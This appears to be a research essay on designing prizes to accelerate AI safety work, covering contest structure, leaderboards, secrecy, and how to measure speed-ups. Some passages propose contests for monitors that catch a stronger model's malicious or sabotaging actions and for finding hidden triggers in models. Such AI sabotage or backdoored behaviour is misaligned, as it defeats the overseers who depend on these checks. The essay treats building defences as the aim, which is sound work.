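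Austin, a commenter on OscarD's essay, argued that a big pot of money matters less than people think. Austin said the blogger Scott Alexander's book review contest is good at finding talented writers, whereas Open Philanthropy's well-paid contests for criticism and new causes "weren't that good". Austin would like a kind of Nobel Prize for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Another commenter replied that money can help a prize become prestigious.

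A new prize has no prestige, and prestige takes time to build. The AI Alignment Prize lost most of its entrants within a year. A sponsor who needs a result next year therefore has to rely on money, or on judges and backers whom researchers already respect.

### One prize or ten

A single large prize is riskier for entrants than several smaller ones, and that risk could discourage them or lead them to try something bolder. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a 54-hour weekend contest in Mexico, where 184 people signed up to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get high-quality medical equipment. The researchers randomly assigned individuals and teams to compete for either a single prize of $15,000 or ten prizes adding up to the same amount, with $6,000 for first place and $600 for each of the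 last six.

About a third of the individuals and teams in each group submitted an entry. Judges ranked the entries in the single-prize group almost 25 percent higher for novelty, but no better on the other four criteria. This is fairly weak evidence because there were only 42 entries, although novelty was the only criterion on which Graff Zivin and Lyons had expected a difference.

If the effect is real, it could matter a lot in a crowded field. In the race model, adding two teams that try a second approach can raise the chance of success more than twenty times as much as adding two that use the usual one. In a neglected field, the number of new teams matters more. The experiment can't show which design attracts more teams, because people signed up before they knew how the prize would be divided. Most of them, including the winner of the $15,000, said afterwards that they preferred several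 prizes.

### First to a goal or best by a deadline

Challenge Works says that a prize for the first team to reach a goal favours speed, while a prize for the best entry by a deadline favours quality and novelty. With a deadline prize, a team that finishes its monitor three months early gains nothing by submitting it early, and may prefer to keep improving it in secret. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) found that in 57 data science contests on Kaggle, about 20 percent of submissions came in the last tenth of the contest, compared with 6 percent in the first tenth.

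Deadlines can still push people to finish a draft, and they work when the sponsor can't define the goal precisely. A sponsor that wants a monitor before a June release could set the deadline in March to leave three months for testing.

A first-to-the-goal prize only works if the sponsor picks a goal that is hard enough to matter and still within reach. The sponsor could also reduce the prize over time. If a $500,000 prize shrank by $20,000 a month, a team that finished in month six instead of month twelve would earn $120,000 more, even if it had no rivals. But a shrinking prize would also encourage rushed work and offer less to someone who has a new idea late in the contest.

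### Interim awards

Early in a long contest, even the leader expects others to catch up, so entrants have little reason to work hard yet. An award for whoever leads at the halfway point gives them a reason to start sooner. But it leaves less money for the final prize, and the higher early scores may discourage people who are behind.

To see which effect is stronger, Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, modelled how the top ten entrants in each of the 57 Kaggle contests decided whether to make another submission. They then simulated the contests with the same prize money divided differently. In most contests, the best arrangement was one award for the first entrant to pass a milestone score and another for the final leader. This raised submissions by 37 percent on average. The best score rose by only 0.047 standard deviations, but the sponsor could have matched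 the original scores with about half the money.

When Lemus and Marshall simulated spreading four awards over a contest, most of the extra submissions came early, especially around the award dates, and slightly fewer came near the end. This is the most direct evidence from these studies that a design choice can bring work forward. They also ran randomised contests for students, where adding a milestone award improved results by more than the model had predicted.

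In the model, submissions fell by 85 percent when the whole purse went to the first entrant to pass a milestone and the milestone score was the same in every contest. Presumably the score was too easy in some contests and out of reach in others. A sponsor who doesn't know how hard the problem is would do better to tie awards to dates. In the model, paying 30 percent of the purse to the leader at the halfway point and 70 percent at the end raised submissions by 13 percent.

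These results may not apply to research that consists of one long attempt. A Kaggle entrant can submit a slightly better answer every day, but a halfway award for alignment research might go to whoever had a head start. Lemus and Marshall also cite a two-stage laboratory contest in which a single final prize increased effort by 41 percent.

OscarD suggests interim awards for a different reason. If the sponsor pays for partial results and promising failures on condition that teams publish them, other teams don't have to repeat the work. This sharing could matter more than the extra effort, because in a crowded field even a small slowdown from secrecy can cancel the time a prize saves.

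### Leaderboards and secrecy

A public leaderboard shows entrants how well they have to do to win. Those close to the lead may then try harder, but those far behind may give up. Lemus and Marshall estimate that leaderboards raised the number of submissions by about 21 percent on average and the best score by 1.7 percent, but lowered the best score in about a fifth of contests.

They also ran 44 ten-day contests with five students in each and gave a randomly chosen half of the contests a leaderboard. Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 submissions, compared with about 8 for those without. However, the prize was a $50 gift card and the task was a simple prediction problem. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) show in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* that a leaderboard can instead reduce both the number of attempts and the quality of the winner in a contest with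 a fixed end date. Their laboratory results largely agreed with this.

Leaderboards seem to help most when attempts are expensive relative to the prize and scores vary widely. Both conditions are probably common in safety research. But a leaderboard shows only scores, so it doesn't help other teams learn how the leader achieved theirs.

If entrants can see that nobody has succeeded after several months, they may decide that the goal is impossible. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) shows that a sponsor can sometimes do better by keeping all results secret until the deadline and then dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeded.

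Suppose two teams compete for a $100,000 prize by trying the same approach to the sabotage monitor. The approach has a 50 percent chance of being workable. If it is, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success. An attempt costs $9,000 and takes three months, and there is time for two.

If the sponsor announces results and pays only the first team to succeed, both teams try once. If both fail, each team puts the chance that the approach can work at only 14 percent. Another attempt would earn it at most about $8,300 on average, so both give up.

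In the secret contest, a team that has failed doesn't know whether the other team succeeded. Based on its own failure, it estimates a 29 percent chance that the approach can work. Another attempt would earn it about $9,900 on average, even though it may have to share the prize, so it tries again. The chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 42 to 49 percent.

Secrecy wouldn't help if the first team to succeed still took the whole prize. A second attempt would then pay only if the other team had also failed, which is when the approach looks least promising. Secrecy also has no advantage if the teams use unrelated approaches, because one team's failure is no evidence about the other's chances.

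The secret contest is worse for an urgent problem. The public contest gives the sponsor a 42 percent chance of having a monitor after three months, while the secret contest makes the sponsor wait the full six months, because using a monitor sooner would reveal that somebody had succeeded. Halac and colleagues acknowledge that this is a disadvantage when delay is harmful. A newer model in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) combines the two designs. The sponsor says nothing in an early phase and then announces each success immediately, and a team that succeeds early has a better chance of winning. This design is meant to maximise total effort, but favouring early success should also help bring work forward.

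### Help with costs

At the National Academies workshop, Philip Brookins of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods suggested that sponsors might reimburse more participants, because people who lose may not enter again. Refunds can also make a prize cheaper, but only if they go to the right people.

In the earlier example of five equally good teams with costs of $100,000 each, the two teams without salaries needed a $500,000 prize to break even. If the sponsor refunds half of those two teams' costs, the prize can fall to $250,000 and the sponsor's total cost to $350,000. If it refunds half of every team's costs, the total is $500,000 again, because most of the refunds go to teams that didn't need them. A sponsor could limit refunds to people with no salary for research in the field, which is much easier to check than whether they would have done the work anyway.

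Another option is to require less work at the start. The MacArthur Foundation's $100 million competition in 2016 required only a proposal, and the eight semi-finalists received technical help. This makes it easier to enter, but the competition then works much more like a grant programme.

### A believable promise

People are less likely to start a two-year project for a prize that may not exist when they finish. If the sponsor has a 25 percent chance of withdrawing each year, the prize has a 56 percent chance of lasting two years, and it has to be about 1.8 times as large as a guaranteed prize to offer the same expected reward. The FTX Future Fund, for example, collapsed seven weeks after it announced its essay prize.

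The sponsor also has to stick to its rules. Challenge Works warns that participants may drop out if a sponsor keeps changing the criteria, but that very rigid rules leave no room for unexpected discoveries. No experiment seems to have measured how much sooner people start when they trust a sponsor. The simplest precaution is to put the money in a separate account and commit to several rounds at the start.

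An *advance market commitment* is a contract in which a donor agrees to buy or subsidise a certain amount of a product at a set price if somebody can supply it. A prize usually pays one lump sum for an invention, but an advance market commitment pays for each unit, so it also rewards production.

The best-known example began in 2009, when donors committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal bacteria, which can cause pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers could expand their factories knowing that somebody would pay for the doses, and children in poor countries may well have received the vaccine sooner as a result. But rich countries had been using a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so the commitment mostly expanded the supply of an existing product. It therefore provides little evidence about new research, where a company has to pay for years of work before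 it knows whether it will have anything to sell.

### Prizes for AI safety problems

OscarD thinks prizes in AI safety are most promising for hardware that verifies how people use computing power. For example, a device might let inspectors confirm that a data centre only runs finished models and doesn't train new ones. A sponsor could promise to buy a certain number of these devices, or offer a prize for a prototype that meets set targets for cost and quality.

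This looks like a good choice in the race model. Chip companies have little commercial reason to restrict what their customers can do, so there may be few parallel efforts. Entries would still be hard to judge, because the device has to work even when the owner of the data centre is trying to cheat. The sponsor could withhold part of the prize until outsiders had spent several months trying to defeat the device. The sponsor would also need to consider when anyone will use the device. If governments take five years to agree on inspections, a device that arrives two years sooner may go unused for those two years.

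OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. One alternative is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment has been solved. But OscarD expects progress to come in many small steps and so doesn't favour one big prize at the end. Someone who makes an important early step would have little reason to expect any of the money.

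Regular awards for the best papers would reward those steps, though judging them takes experts' time. OscarD suggests the awards could exclude work done inside frontier AI companies, because cash motivates independent and academic researchers more. Excluding that work would also avoid paying some of the people most likely to have done it anyway.

Goals in AI control are easier to specify. A contest could ask for a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and within a set computing limit, which is close to the sabotage monitor. But a problem that is easy to score also suits AI agents, so a sponsor should probably try agents first and offer the prize only if they fail.

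Some interpretability problems, such as finding a hidden trigger, also have checkable answers. OscarD warns that the field could change direction within a year, citing the decline of sparse autoencoders as an example. A prize for a particular method could then keep people working on it after others had found something better.

### What an extra hour of research costs

In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities roughly estimated what a very large alignment prize would achieve. The author spent about 16 hours on the whole investigation and described it as very preliminary.

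The estimate starts with a guess that people have spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Multiplying by seven gives 7 million hours for all of them over about twenty years. The author guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research. The author would be surprised if a $100 million prize attracted much less work. If it attracted the same amount, the cost would be about $570 per hour.

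The first two rows of the table come from Rethink Priorities, which gave the second outcome a 5 percent chance. The other two rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption | $1 billion prize | $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|
| 175,000 hours, full payment | $5,700 an hour | $570 an hour |
| 1.75 million hours, full payment | $570 | $57 |
| 175,000 hours, but the prize caused only a tenth of them | $57,000 | $5,700 |
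| 175,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of paying out | $570 | $57 |

The biggest problem is that the 7 million hours include work the prize didn't cause. Mathematicians and computer scientists were working on these problems long before 2000, and most would have continued without it. The author later doubted this baseline too, partly because the Millennium Prizes have a prestige that a new alignment prize would lack. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that somebody wins. An unclaimed prize costs little, although the sponsor can't safely spend the money on anything else while the offer is open.

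A researcher who costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $75 an hour. If a prize costs $570 per hour of work, the same money would buy nearly eight times as many hours through salaries. Prizes can also cost far less, as in Anthropic's February 2025 jailbreak demo, where participants earned about $15 an hour on average.

How much time 175,000 hours would save depends on where they go. If the whole field works a million hours a year, they equal about nine weeks of its work. If they all go to a problem with ten full-time researchers, they equal almost nine years of that group's work, though some of the work would be duplicated and some steps can't happen in parallel. Rethink Priorities concluded that the prize would be worthwhile only if it had a reasonable chance of producing solutions that nobody would otherwise find, or if it greatly expanded the field's reach and prestige.

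### Who should judge?

Unpredictable judges weaken the incentive to do better work. Suppose two teams enter a contest. If the judges always pick the better entry, producing it is worth the whole prize. If they pick it 77 percent of the time, the worse entry wins the other 23 percent, so being better is worth only the difference, 54 percent of the prize. If they pick it 60 percent of the time, being better is worth 20 percent.

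*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared proposals by scoring them, discussing their disagreements and then revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would do that well about one time in 25, so the model's result may be partly luck.

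A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did very little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. Contest judges also usually see finished work with results, which makes their task easier in one way. But the 77 percent is still worrying because it comes from pairs on which the experts felt confident, and close decisions between good entries are probably less predictable.

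For now, a sponsor could use AI to rerun experiments and look for errors, but have people choose the winners. The sponsor could also publish several sample entries with the judges' scores before the contest opens, so that entrants have to guess less about how entries will be judged.

### Measuring the time saved

According to the National Academies, the prize organiser Nesta Challenges asks before launching a prize whether it will accelerate progress or only reward past success. Afterwards it evaluates whether the prize produced a solution, whether the innovators became more capable, and whether there were wider effects, but these criteria don't measure when the solution arrived.

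A sponsor could collect forecasts before it announces the prize. Forecasters would estimate when somebody will reach the goal with the prize and without it. The difference is their estimate of the speed-up, and the sponsor can later compare the actual date with the forecast for no prize.

A single contest would provide very little evidence of whether a prize sped up the work. In the race model with ten existing teams, the average wait is a year, but there is a 22 percent chance of success within three months and a 14 percent chance of waiting more than two years. With that much variation, one contest couldn't reveal a saving of two months. If sponsors collected forecasts for many prizes, they could at least see whether results tended to arrive earlier than expected.

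Surveys of entrants can help explain any difference. The sponsor should ask entrants at registration what they would otherwise be working on, when they started, and whether they already have a draft. Graff Zivin and Lyons similarly surveyed participants before announcing the winners. The judges shouldn't see the answers, or entrants will have a reason to exaggerate the prize's effect. If the answers suggest that two of twelve teams would not otherwise have worked on the problem, the race model gives a saving of about two months, using the same hazard rate as before. Checking a sample of answers against dated drafts or code would make the estimate more reliable.

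The most convincing way to test whether prizes bring work forward is to choose the prize problems at random. A sponsor that has twenty deserving problems but can afford only ten prizes could draw the ten by lot, then record when anyone solves each of the twenty, using the same standard for all of them. The ten left out would show roughly how long the other ten would have taken without prizes.

With twenty problems, a sponsor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the prizes made solutions arrive about 3.5 times as fast, even if people eventually solved all twenty. It would take about 65 solved problems to detect a doubling of speed, and more than 900 to detect the effect of adding two teams to an existing ten. Sponsors would therefore have to pool results over several years, or measure something that changes sooner, such as how many new teams start work within six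 months.

The comparison would also exaggerate the benefit if the prizes drew researchers away from the problems without them, because that would delay solutions to those problems. To limit this, the sponsor could choose problems that different groups of researchers work on, and keep the list of those without prizes private until the study ends.
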